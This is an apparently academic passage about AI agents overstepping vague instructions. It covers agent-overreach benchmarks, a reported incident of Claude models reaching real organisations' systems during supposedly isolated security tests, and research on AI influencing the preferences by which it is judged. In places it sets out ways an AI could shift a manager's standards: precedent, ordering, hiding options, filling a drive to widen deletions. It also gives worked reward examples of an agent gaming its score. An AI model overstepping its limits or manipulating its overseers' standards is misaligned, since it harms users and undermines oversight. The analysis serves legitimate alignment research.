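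In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks the user had set. One group approved or refused each action, and a second saw only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

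The group that wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that decided every action separately, even though the rule writers had thought about their limits beforehand. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times out of three. Yan cannot say why they approved more often than the other groups, because the rule writers saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them.

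Some people also contradicted what they had said before the day began. In 56 cases, a person had said that the assistant should never take a certain action but had written a rule that led it to ask. When asked, people approved 24 of those actions. If the office AI asks the manager on Monday whether it may ever delete timesheets, and on Wednesday whether it may delete a particular one, she could give different answers even though her needs haven't changed.

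### Each benchmark has its own line

These percentages all measure violations of limits that the researchers defined, and each study defined them differently. Zhang, Wan and colleagues use what they call a strict literal interpretation, under which anything the user's words do not directly entail is excess. They distinguish this from what the user would prefer and from what a company's rules would permit. Zhang, Li and colleagues start from actions that a real source had described as unauthorised. Yan uses the tasks set for the simulated day and separates them from what the participant would personally allow. The 19.2% in AuthorizationBench and the 17.1% for Claude Code therefore do not show that agents are about equally bad at both kinds of task.

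The literal standard is also harder to apply outside data retrieval. It combines two principles, that only what the words entail is authorised and that the smallest sufficient set is best. These can conflict when the manager says "Delete the old files on the shared drive so that we have enough room." Suppose deleting one old video would free enough space. If satisfying the request means making enough room, the AI should delete only that video. If it means deleting the old files, the AI has to delete all of them. The benchmark's designers would have to choose between her words and her purpose before they could count any violations.

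Some actions fall outside a request by any reasonable standard. A request to tidy a folder does not authorise an agent to delete the only copy of a live system's access details. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete and finds that it has already deleted some. The emails were promotions, but she had asked only for suggestions. In another case, an agent with permission to consult a forum about a programming error posts sensitive code there under the user's name.

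The "update on my finances" is a better candidate for a borderline case. It clearly covers the current account balance and not the user's address, but it may or may not cover the savings balance. A call to the airport to confirm a flight may be another borderline case. It was outside the tasks in Yan's study, yet 30 of the 34 people who decided on each action separately approved it. Only 12 of the same 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. These approvals show what people will accept when asked, which is related to what the original request covered but doesn't settle it.

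Disagreements between judges are another sign of borderline cases. In AuthorizationBench, an automated judge and a human annotator agreed on 97 of 100 runs about whether the agent had overstepped. The paper describes one of the three disagreements. A user had asked an agent to send her performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers with a short memo. The human annotator thought this went beyond sending dates, while the automated judge treated the additions as ordinary background. They agreed on what the agent had sent but not on what "dates" covered. This is a good example of a borderline case, but one example cannot show that people and automated judges generally disagree near a boundary.

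The coding study has more disagreement. Of the 50 runs that Qu and colleagues sampled, a program flagged 25 as overeager, and human reviewers upheld 19 of those flags. Much of the difference came from a badly specified trap, but the reviewers also found some of the forbidden actions defensible in context. The two reviewers disagreed with each other about six of the 50 runs.

For *OVERACT*, two annotators disagreed about the smallest set of tools for 22 of 240 requests, mostly over whether a moderately specific request covered related information. They resolved every disagreement in favour of the smaller set. This is sensible because a benchmark needs a definite answer for each case, but it sets a single answer for requests that the annotators themselves read differently. An agent's score on those requests therefore shows how cautious it is, not whether it understood the user.

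The same feature limits what these studies can contribute to the dispute about shifting boundaries. They show that agents behave differently when the wording, the tools or the surrounding software change, but none of the four tested whether the boundary of a person's intention moves too. To test that, researchers would have to change what the person needs and ask whether the same action then falls within the request. For example, they could tell one group of people that an office is short of 20 gigabytes of storage and another that it is short of 200, and ask each group whether the manager meant for a two-year-old file to be deleted.

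### The context an agent believes it is in

The file called ".env.old" also shows how an agent can misjudge a clear case. An agent that went by the name might have taken the file for an abandoned copy, but it was the only copy, and the user did not want to lose it. The limits of her request depend on the actual context, while the agent acts on what it believes the context to be.

An agent that oversteps may be wrong about the facts, as when it thinks a file has a backup. It may know the facts but misjudge how much the user's words cover. Or it may recognise the limit and go past it. The benchmarks count actions, so their rates combine all three cases, though the remedies would be quite different. AuthorizationBench includes some tasks designed to produce factual errors, in which a forged approval makes the agent think it has more authority than the user gave it. The benchmark still counts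 acting on the forgery as overstepping.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a serious case that came to light in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Anthropic later identified a fourth incident, from January.

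The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic's view that in most cases the models held "a false belief about whether the environment was real". The models responded differently to signs that this belief was false. Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* reports that in two of its four runs, one model noted that its target appeared genuine, but then reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise. Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that another model stopped when it concluded that the system it had reached was real and unrelated to the test. All of this is Anthropic's own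 reading of its transcripts, and a model's written reasoning may not fully show what it was responding to.

Hamit adds that Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That is plausible for a model that had no reason to doubt its instructions, but less convincing for the one that noticed its target looked real and carried on. The instructions were some evidence that everything it could reach was simulated, but the model had just found evidence to the contrary, and it needed more than the instructions to dismiss that evidence.

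In these incidents the people who set the task shared the mistake, and the same could happen in the office. Suppose the manager says, "This is only a test copy of the drive, so delete whatever you like," but it is actually the live drive. If the AI deletes this year's contracts, it has done what her words allowed but not what she intended, since she gave permission only because she thought nothing real was at stake. An AI with no sign of the error could hardly be blamed. But if it sees that a colleague edited one of the contracts a minute ago, it has reason to doubt that the drive is a copy, and it should check with the manager before deleting anything else.

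## How an AI could shift the standards people apply

An AI that asks the manager before deleting anything still influences her answer, because it chooses which files to show her, in what order and alongside which others. It can also rearrange the drive between questions. On contextualist and interest-relative theories, an AI that changes what people say, compare or need can also change which files count as old.

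An AI could shift people's standards without trying to. Training that rewards approvals may favour whatever way of asking gets the most of them, and an AI that lists files by date for convenience still puts them in an order that could affect how people judge them.

### Six routes

The AI could get a borderline judgement accepted as a precedent. Suppose it asks the manager whether a list of lunch orders untouched for 20 months is old. She readily says yes, since nobody will miss it. On the conversational version of contextualism, and on Soames's rule in particular, her answer sets a standard for other office files. A budget spreadsheet untouched for 20 months is then old too, though she might have hesitated if the AI had asked about it first. Lewis's rule of accommodation makes this even easier, because the AI could write "I've listed the old files below" and take her silence as agreement.

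An AI could also draw attention to one similarity and not another. Under Graff's similarity constraint, when people compare two similar files, either both are old or neither is, but the constraint doesn't settle which. Suppose the manager has just classified a file as old because it has been untouched for 605 days. If the AI then shows her a 600-day file beside it, she will be inclined to call that one old too. If the AI instead shows her the 600-day file beside a 595-day file that she has decided to keep, she will be inclined to keep both. Raffman's earlier, psychological theory predicts the same thing.

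On Graff's account, what satisfies a vague desire depends on which options are live. Suppose videos take up most of the drive, and the AI moves them to a folder from which nobody can delete anything. The manager can now get her 200 gigabytes only by deleting documents, so documents that are much newer may start to count as old. If the AI left the videos where they were but didn't mention them, she might give much the same answers as if it had moved them. It is less clear that the standard itself would change, because she could still delete the videos.

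The AI also affects how much effort people need to tell cases apart. On Graff's theory, this effort helps determine which files are the same for present purposes. Suppose 300 files have gone unopened for between 18 and 30 months. If the manager has to open each one and spend two minutes on it, sorting them takes ten hours, and she may reasonably treat them all alike. If the AI shows her previews she can judge in five seconds each, the job takes 25 minutes, and small differences become worth acting on. A single "approve all" button could therefore make files count as the same when they would have counted as different with a better list.

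The AI could also change what is typical, and so change the norm in Graff's analysis. For example, it could send everyone weekly links to their files, so that people open most of them every few months. If the norm falls from 12 months to 4, and six months beyond the norm still counts as significant, the standard falls from 18 months to 10. On Graff's theory, deleting the oldest files should not have this effect, just as the accident in her basketball example did not. But people's judgements may not follow the theory here.

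Finally, the AI could change what people need or care about. If the office needs only 20 gigabytes and the AI writes another 180 gigabytes of backups, the standard falls from 48 months to 18. A 30-month-old file that didn't count as old before now does, if needs count in Graff's theory regardless of where they came from. The AI could also influence the manager's concerns, for example by reminding her every morning of the legal risks of keeping old records. Those reminders might be good advice or exaggerated warnings, and the theory treats the two alike if they change her interests in the same way.

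On MacFarlane's view, getting a judgement accepted is the only route that would move the boundary directly. The other routes would only give people reasons to move it. Clear cases do not change on any of these theories, but a good deal of useful work may fall between 18 and 48 months.

### What a changed verdict can mean

Suppose the manager refuses to let a file be deleted in January and approves its deletion in June. Her standard may have changed, so that 20 months is now long enough. Or she may have better information, such as news that the file has a backup or a clearer idea of what she wanted all along. If we know only that she approved 40% of files in January and 60% in June, the sample may also have changed, because the AI had moved on to older files or somebody else was answering for her. The theories of shifting boundaries concern changed standards, so evidence for them has to rule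 out these other explanations.

Several experiments and large data sets bear on how people's standards change, but none by itself shows an AI changing a standard on purpose. Some involved no AI, and in the others people's judgements changed while they were looking at AI output that nobody had designed for that purpose.

### When clear cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven experiments on how a category changes when its instances become scarce. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onwards.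 By the last 200 dots, the second group was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had barely changed.

The effect appeared among 39 students even though the experimenters had told those in the decreasing group that blue dots would become less common. In a study of 91 students, the experimenters asked some participants to answer consistently and offered some of these a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The bonus seems to have weakened the effect without removing it. A sudden drop in blue dots had about as strong an effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common, people's category of blue narrowed.

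The effect also occurred with more complex categories. As threatening faces became rarer, 48 students began to count milder faces as threats. In the last experiment, participants played members of an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

This is good evidence that the change in the sample changed people's standard, because they answered differently about dots of the same colour without having learned anything new about those dots. Levari and colleagues make the stronger claim that purple dots began to look blue. Key presses can't show this, since people may just have become more willing to answer "blue". The key presses also don't settle the dispute between Raffman's two theories.

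An AI on the shared drive could produce this effect by deleting the clearly old files first and leaving the doubtful ones until last, even though that order seems prudent. Each deletion makes clearly old files rarer among those the manager still has to review. If she reacts as the students did, she will become more willing to call a file old just as the AI reaches the doubtful files, where her judgement matters most. The AI could counteract this by mixing in clearly old files that she has already judged, to keep their share of the list roughly steady.

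Whether it should do so depends on what the category is for. Levari and colleagues think that a shopper's concept of "ripe" should expand to include speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but that a police officer's concept of "assault" should not expand to include jaywalking when violent crime falls. "Old" seems closer to "ripe" when the manager is deciding what the office can spare, and closer to "assault" when she is applying a company rule about how long to keep records.

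Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that people searching for rare targets typically become more reluctant to report one. The direction can depend on whether they get feedback after each answer. Such feedback wasn't possible with the dots, because "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer near the border. *Hip fracture or not?* found that experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when they were rare, although the statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak (p = 0.04).

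Rarity might loosen the manager's standard if she never hears what became of the files she gave up. But she might become stricter if colleagues complain each time a deletion causes them a problem, so an AI could not count on rarity to loosen her standard.

### The order of the questions

Even if the AI shows the manager the same files, it can choose where to start. If she has to judge each file in turn from the oldest to the newest (a forced march), she might keep saying "old" for longer than she would if the files came in random order. This persistence is one form of hysteresis. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, studied series of colours running from one category into another and reported the opposite effect, enhanced contrast, in which people stop using the first category sooner.

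The order that gets an AI more approvals would depend on which effect occurs. Suppose the manager would switch between "old" and "not old" at about 600 days if order had no influence. With persistence, she might keep saying "old" down to 560 days when she starts with the oldest file, but keep saying "not old" up to 640 days when she starts with the newest. The AI would then get more deletions approved by starting with the oldest. With enhanced contrast, the two thresholds would be swapped, so the AI would get more approved by starting with the newest.

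Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley explain their result by distinguishing a strict from a tolerant use of colour words. A colour on the border between blue and green counts as both on the tolerant use and as neither on the strict use. Someone who switches early has therefore not made a mistake about the colour, since one use allows each word and the other rules it out.

Only the order differs, so better information or a changed sample can't explain these order effects. But like the hysteresis in Raffman's book, they don't show whether the word's extension changes too.

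Raffman (2017) hypothesises that vague words can apply to things that vary continuously, such as colours, only if there are order effects. She takes this to suggest that colours are not objective properties, physical or otherwise. That conclusion would be less surprising for "old", since a file's age can be objective even if its being old is not. But if order effects are unavoidable, the AI may have no neutral order in which to show the manager the files and discover her true cut-off. It could show her the files oldest first and then newest first, and treat those on which her answers differ as borderline.

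### Finding out what one wants

People also revise their standards because they see something they had not thought of. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals who build products on language models spend up to 40 minutes using a tool for checking a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool used their marks to choose automatic tests for criteria such as "no hashtags".

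Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

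Adding a criterion after discovering a new kind of error seems to be a response to better information. As one participant put it, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The move from "all" to "most" looks more like a changed standard, apparently prompted by the quality of the model's work. With a better model, the participants might have kept the stricter rule. Or both may have realised they had never needed every entity to be a proper noun. The study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody regraded a fixed set of outputs under controlled conditions.

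One participant twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Those grades worked much like a precedent, except that the participant had set it alone. An AI that reminded the manager of what she had said about the lunch orders would rely on the same wish to be consistent.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) followed up on criteria drift in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts, ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria after reading only the request to a model, and again after reading its answer. The criteria drifted in this study too, and they also converged. After reading the answer, all three groups produced criteria about features it explicitly contained. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone at this stage risks fitting the criteria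 to a flawed answer.

An AI that produces the first draft has some influence over the standard people use to judge it. If it shows a manager a list of proposed deletions and then asks for her rule about old files, she may write a rule about what is on the list and forget the shared calendars that are not. The list may also remind her of real problems, but the AI chose what to include. She could write a rough rule before opening the list and compare it with the one she would write afterwards.

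### Judging the same thing twice

The most direct way to rule out a changed sample is to have the same people judge the same thing again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, did this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Every researcher rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea in each of two waves, typically about three weeks apart. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know that one would be repeated.

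The average rating for overall quality rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no average change. Individual ratings were unstable. Their test-retest reliability was 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a single researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. The study therefore shows inconsistency more clearly than it shows a standard moving in one direction. Researchers gave considerations such as originality and clarity much the same relative weight as before.

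Between the waves, Zhang, Wang and Chen adjusted an automated evaluator to match the first ratings and had it select the AI-generated ideas for the second wave. The apparent improvement in these ideas disappeared once they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's ratings. For example, if the AI ideas rose from 6.0 to 6.5 and the repeated idea rose from 5.0 to 5.4, only 0.1 of the improvement would remain. This correction is a sensible precaution, but it could hide a real gain if the repeated idea's ratings rose by chance.

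A much larger data set provides stronger evidence of a trend. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a request and compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can prefer one answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The study covers only votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

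For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, one in 2023 and one in 2024. The share rose for all of them, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Chen and colleagues model a vote with a threshold r, the quality an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. If q_A and q_B are the qualities that the voter perceives in the two answers, then

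the vote is "both are bad" if and only if max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose two answers score 65 and 50. A voter with a threshold of 60 picks the better answer, but if her threshold rises to 70, she rejects both, though she would still say which was better. So dissatisfaction can rise while the ranking of the models stays the same, as happened in 2024. When voters did choose an answer, they picked the stronger model's about as often in August as in January.

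But the voter would also reject both answers if her threshold stayed at 60 and she had become better at spotting flaws, so that she now rated the first answer at only 58. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the votes whether voters raised their thresholds or looked more closely. Only a higher threshold is a changed standard in the sense that matters here, since looking more closely is a way of getting better information.

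A change in who voted does not explain the rise. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter with their own earlier votes, the rise was 1.90 points a month, although they identified voters by network address, which may not always belong to one person. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. A change in the requests is harder to rule out. The rise was still 1.63 points after adjusting for the requests' language, subject and difficulty, but the records did not include their text.

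The most natural explanation is that better models changed what people thought of as typical. By the site's own ratings, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across all models, including new ones, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). This is consistent with changing norms but doesn't establish that they were the cause. Model quality rose almost exactly in step with time, so anything else that grew over those months could be responsible. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make the same voter harsher in the next, so any adjustment must have been slower. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by showing people stronger or weaker AI and then having them rate the same saved answers.

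If the explanation is right, AI systems collectively raised people's standard for AI without anyone planning it. The change also put the older models at a disadvantage. An AI that gained from approval would have more reason to lower people's expectations.

Chen and colleagues also tested a correction for the drift. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model, and then subtracted it. The average rise on the models' own pairs fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so most of the change was common to all the models. This does not show that the voters caused it, because the correction would also remove the effect of requests becoming harder for every model.

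The office could do something similar by setting aside 50 files as a reference set and asking the manager every few months which of them are old. If she picks 20 in January and 30 in June, with the files' ages frozen as of January, her standard has changed. She might have a good reason for the change. Chen and colleagues advise against removing all drift, because a current measure of satisfaction should reflect a real change in what users need. The reference set would show the manager that her standard had shifted, but she would still have to find out whether the video contract or the AI's backups had caused it.

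### A rubric with the same words

Developers increasingly train models against written rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model uses to score each answer. A rubric might seem to avoid the problem of shifting human standards, because its wording can stay fixed. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that the meaning of a criterion can nevertheless drift during training. They give three causes:

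- The answers change as the model improves. "Factual accuracy" may come to mean something different when most answers are correct.
- The model learns to satisfy the letter of a criterion while violating its spirit.
- The scorer changes, because developers retrain it on the model's new answers.

Retraining the scorer is the clearest case of a changed standard, and it lets the model's output directly influence how the scorer judges later output. The changing answers are primarily a change in the sample, though they could also alter the standard, as the rarer blue dots did. Satisfying only the letter of a criterion seems different from both, because the model can exploit the gap between what the rubric rewards and what its writers wanted while the standard stays the same.

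Shan and Shao propose to measure drift by scoring a fixed set of answers at the start of training and again later:

Drift(c_k, t) = 1 − corr(s_t, s_0)

Here c_k is one criterion in the rubric, s_0 is the set of scores the fixed answers received on that criterion at the start, and s_t is the set of their scores at training step t. The correlation, corr, measures how closely the two sets agree, for example in how they rank the answers. If the correlation falls too far, developers should rewrite the rubric or have a person check it.

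Suppose four answers score 9, 7, 5 and 3 at the start and 7, 9, 3 and 5 later. The rank correlation is 0.6, so the drift is 0.4. Now suppose the later scores are 7, 5, 3 and 1. The order is unchanged, so the correlation is 1 and the measured drift is zero. But if an answer needs 6 points to pass, two answers passed at the start and only one passes later. The formula would miss the kind of change that Chen and colleagues found, in which the passing standard seems to have shifted without changing the ranking. Developers could catch it by also comparing the average scores.

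The formula also can't use the fixed set to detect a model that has begun to satisfy only the letter of the rubric. That change would show up in the new answers, but if the scorer stays the same, it should give the fixed answers the same scores whatever the model in training has learned.

Shan and Shao say of their measure that "its empirical validation remains open". They also classify semantic drift as their own synthesis of earlier work rather than an established finding. Their proposal therefore describes a plausible way for a standard to shift during training, but it is not yet evidence of how often or how far this happens. Having a person check the rubric would help, but that person's own standard may have shifted since the rubric was written. The checker should therefore also grade the fixed answers, preferably without seeing the earlier scores.

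## Whether a boundary the AI has moved is still the intended one

An AI that has lowered the standard for "old" might go on to delete files that only the lower standard counts as old. Someone could defend those deletions with an argument that seems to rely only on what contextualist and interest-relative theories already claim:

1. Which files the manager's instruction covers depends on the context, including how much room the office needs.
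2. The AI changed the context by filling the drive with its own data, so that the office needs 200 gigabytes instead of 20.
3. The boundary therefore lies where the new context puts it, at 18 months instead of 48.
4. Deleting a file untouched for 30 months is therefore within what the manager intended.

If the argument works, an AI can widen its own instructions by causing problems for the people who gave them. That is hard to believe, even though the AI need not have lied to anyone and the manager still wants what she wanted on Monday.

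### Testing the steps

The first step is true, but only of borderline cases. The AI can't apply the argument to this week's payroll file, but it can still apply it to a lot of files, because many may have gone unopened for 18 to 48 months.

The second step may be false even if the AI has written 180 gigabytes of logs. On Graff's theory, the available options help determine which differences matter, and one option is to delete the logs. Deleting them would recover nearly all the space without harming anybody, so the office would have little more reason than before to give up a 30-month-old file. The argument can succeed only if the AI removes this option too, perhaps by writing records that the company must keep by law. The discussion below assumes that nobody can delete the AI's data.

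The office's needs also stay the same if the AI falsely tells the manager that the drive is full. On the psychological version of contextualism, the false report might still lower the standard, since it could change what she is disposed to call old. That seems a good reason not to use that version as an account of what she intended.

The third step assumes that the boundary depends on the office's needs when the AI acts. It could instead depend on the office's needs when the manager gave the instruction, which would leave the boundary at 48 months. None of the theories determines which of these times counts for an instruction, so the third step doesn't follow from the first two.

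On Thursday the manager looks at the full drive and agrees that 30-month-old files can go. As with the 20-month-old spreadsheet, her agreement gives permission but doesn't show what she intended on Monday. This time she is also choosing among the options the AI has left her, and she might withdraw her agreement if she learned where the 180 gigabytes came from.

Even someone who accepts the third step can reject the fourth. Suppose a landlord tells a glazier to replace any broken window in a building, and the glazier breaks ten windows and replaces them. The windows really were broken, and the glazier understood the word correctly. But the landlord did not intend to pay for this. He meant the instruction to cover windows that broke without the glazier's help, even if he never considered that the glazier might break some. Similarly, the manager can intend a greater need for space to widen what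 the AI may delete, except where the AI created the need. A 30-month-old file could then count as old on Wednesday and still not be one she intended the AI to delete.

It is fairly clear that the manager would have objected if somebody had described the plan to her on Monday, so this reply is not just something added afterwards to get the right answer, though it may look that way.

But she would not exclude every need the AI creates. Any program that works on a drive writes some logs, and she may have asked for backups herself. One unrequested megabyte is fine and 180 pointless gigabytes are not, but no single megabyte seems to make the difference. So the exclusion has a vague boundary too, which an AI could also try to shift, for instance by getting people used to larger and larger logs. Some cases would still be clear, such as an AI filling a drive in order to delete more of other people's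 files.

### What filling the drive is worth

To see the AI's incentive, suppose it gets +1 for each deleted file that the standard counts as old and −1 for every other deleted file. When the manager gives the instruction, the office needs 20 gigabytes, and the drive holds 40 files untouched for more than 48 months and another 100 untouched for 18 to 48 months.

If the AI leaves the drive alone and deletes the 40 oldest files, it scores 40. If it fills the drive and deletes all 140, its score depends on the standard:

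| What the AI does | Score by the original standard (48 months) | Score by the later standard (18 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the drive alone and deletes 40 files | 40 | 40 |
| Fills the drive and deletes 140 files | 40 − 100 = −60 | 140 |

An AI that maximises its score under the standard in force when it deletes the files will fill the drive first, because 140 points is more than 40. It earns the extra 100 points without judging any file more accurately. The office gains nothing, because the extra deletions only free the space the AI filled, and it loses 100 more files.

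The AI doesn't need to be sure which standard people will use. If *p* is the probability that its assessors use the later standard, filling the drive has an expected score of 140*p* − 60(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 60. This exceeds 40 whenever *p* is greater than one half, which is plausible if assessors go by their present concerns.

Anchoring the score to the original standard removes the incentive. But suppose the office itself fills the drive, with film for the video contract. The original standard still gives 40 for deleting 40 files and −60 for deleting 140, although people in the office now want all 140 gone. An anchored AI would leave them short of space and count deleting all 140 as a mistake. The manager could give a new instruction, which is a small burden for a single job but a larger one for a standing instruction, because she would have to notice every relevant change in the office's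 needs.

The drive is equally full in both cases, and the office needs the same amount of room. Only the history differs, and that history is irrelevant under a theory based only on present needs.

### Which preferences should count

The general form of this problem is that an AI can change the preferences by which people evaluate it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of it. Most methods of training AI to act on people's preferences assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that might happen. In their model the person can have several. It has five parts:

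- *S*, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible "cognitive states", each of which covers whatever affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- *A*, the AI's possible actions
- *T*, the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action
- *R*_θ, a reward function for each cognitive state θ

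Because *T* covers the cognitive state, an action can change the person as well as the world, and two of her reward functions may assign different rewards to the same event. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function she could come to have.

The main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, he gives a reward of −100 to being shown a theory and 10 to nothing happening. Being shown one converts him, and he then gives 100 to being shown more and −100 to nothing happening. Suppose the AI adds up the rewards he gives at each step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. By this measure, the AI should convert him, even though he strongly objected at first.

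One could instead use the rewards of the original Bob throughout, or of the Bob he ends up as. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. In effect, each is a choice about whose standard counts:

| Objective | Standard that evaluates the AI's acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at the time of each act | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
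| Final reward | The person's standard at the end | Ignores what people wanted before the AI influenced them |
| Initial reward | The person's standard at the start | Can lock people into their first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The standard the person would have had at each time without the AI | Cannot count improvements due to the AI, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The standard at the time, provided the AI doesn't alter how standards evolve | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
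| Myopic reward | The standard at the time, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One standard chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All the standards the person could come to have | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Initial reward resembles the instruction rule, real-time reward resembles the action rule, and final reward resembles the assessment rule. In the office drive case, real-time and final reward both favour filling the drive. Initial reward doesn't, but it also rules out the extra deletions when the video contract fills the drive.

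Influence is hard to avoid. For a simple class of situations in which a person's reward function can change only once, Carroll and colleagues prove that if the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than before it, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always cause the change. Having the AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. A recommender that looks one step ahead will show users clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose, while one that looks further ahead avoids clickbait but has more time to gain reward from other kinds of influence.

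Anchoring to the person's initial standard causes a different problem. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences, and later gives up those beliefs, an AI that maximises initial reward will try to convert him back. In an example based on the cooking game Overcooked, a human player at first cares only about delivering finished soups, but enjoys any task more after doing it. A robot that uses this initial preference has a reason to stop the player from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise the team's score. Similarly, if the office AI lost a point whenever a colleague deleted a 30-month-old file, it would have a reason to lock those files, even if the office badly needed the space.

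Initial reward doesn't even remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI that follows this ambition should push him into poetry, even though he will hate being a poet.

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table and their own proposal, is the most cautious. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. ParetoUD then rules out any such policy if another one is better under some of these reward functions and no worse under the rest. For Bob, only inaction qualifies. The office drive leaves the AI more room to act, since doing nothing scores 0 by either standard and deleting the 40 oldest files scores 40 by both.

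But the criterion may permit too much. If the AI deletes those 40 files and 30 of the younger ones, it scores 40 − 30 = 10 by the original standard and 70 by the later one. Both beat doing nothing, so the criterion permits this policy, and would permit deleting up to 40 of the younger files. Good deletions can offset bad ones because the criterion evaluates policies as a whole. Applying the test to each file separately could prevent that.

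A contextualist might object that this multiplies reward functions unnecessarily, since one reward function could take the person's cognitive state as an input, much as "old", on Graff's view, expresses one property that applies to different files as needs change. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either amounts to real-time reward, with all its problems, or leaves open which cognitive state should evaluate which act. That seems right, and the manager's instruction similarly leaves open whether to use Monday's needs or Wednesday's.

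In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more. With the same numbers, this example has exactly the same formal structure as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge and not of Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues infer that the right objective may not be identifiable from a problem's formal structure alone. It would then have to depend on other facts, plausibly including how the AI brought about the change and whether it bypassed the person's judgement.

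### When an AI can rig what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied an AI that has to learn its reward function while already acting on it. In their running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever answer comes first. Becoming a banker offers a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and so isn't learning which career to pursue.

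A learning process is *riggable* if the reward function that the AI can expect to end up with depends on how it behaves. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle the reward function and the AI's experience only provides evidence about those facts. In simplified notation, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, h is everything the AI has done and observed, and μ is an environment, meaning a full account of how the world would respond to the AI. The sum runs over all environments the AI might be in. The AI's actions can change P(μ | h), its evidence about which environment it is in, but not P(R | μ), the link between the environment and the reward function. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know what they agree on, asking either one only reveals the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable.

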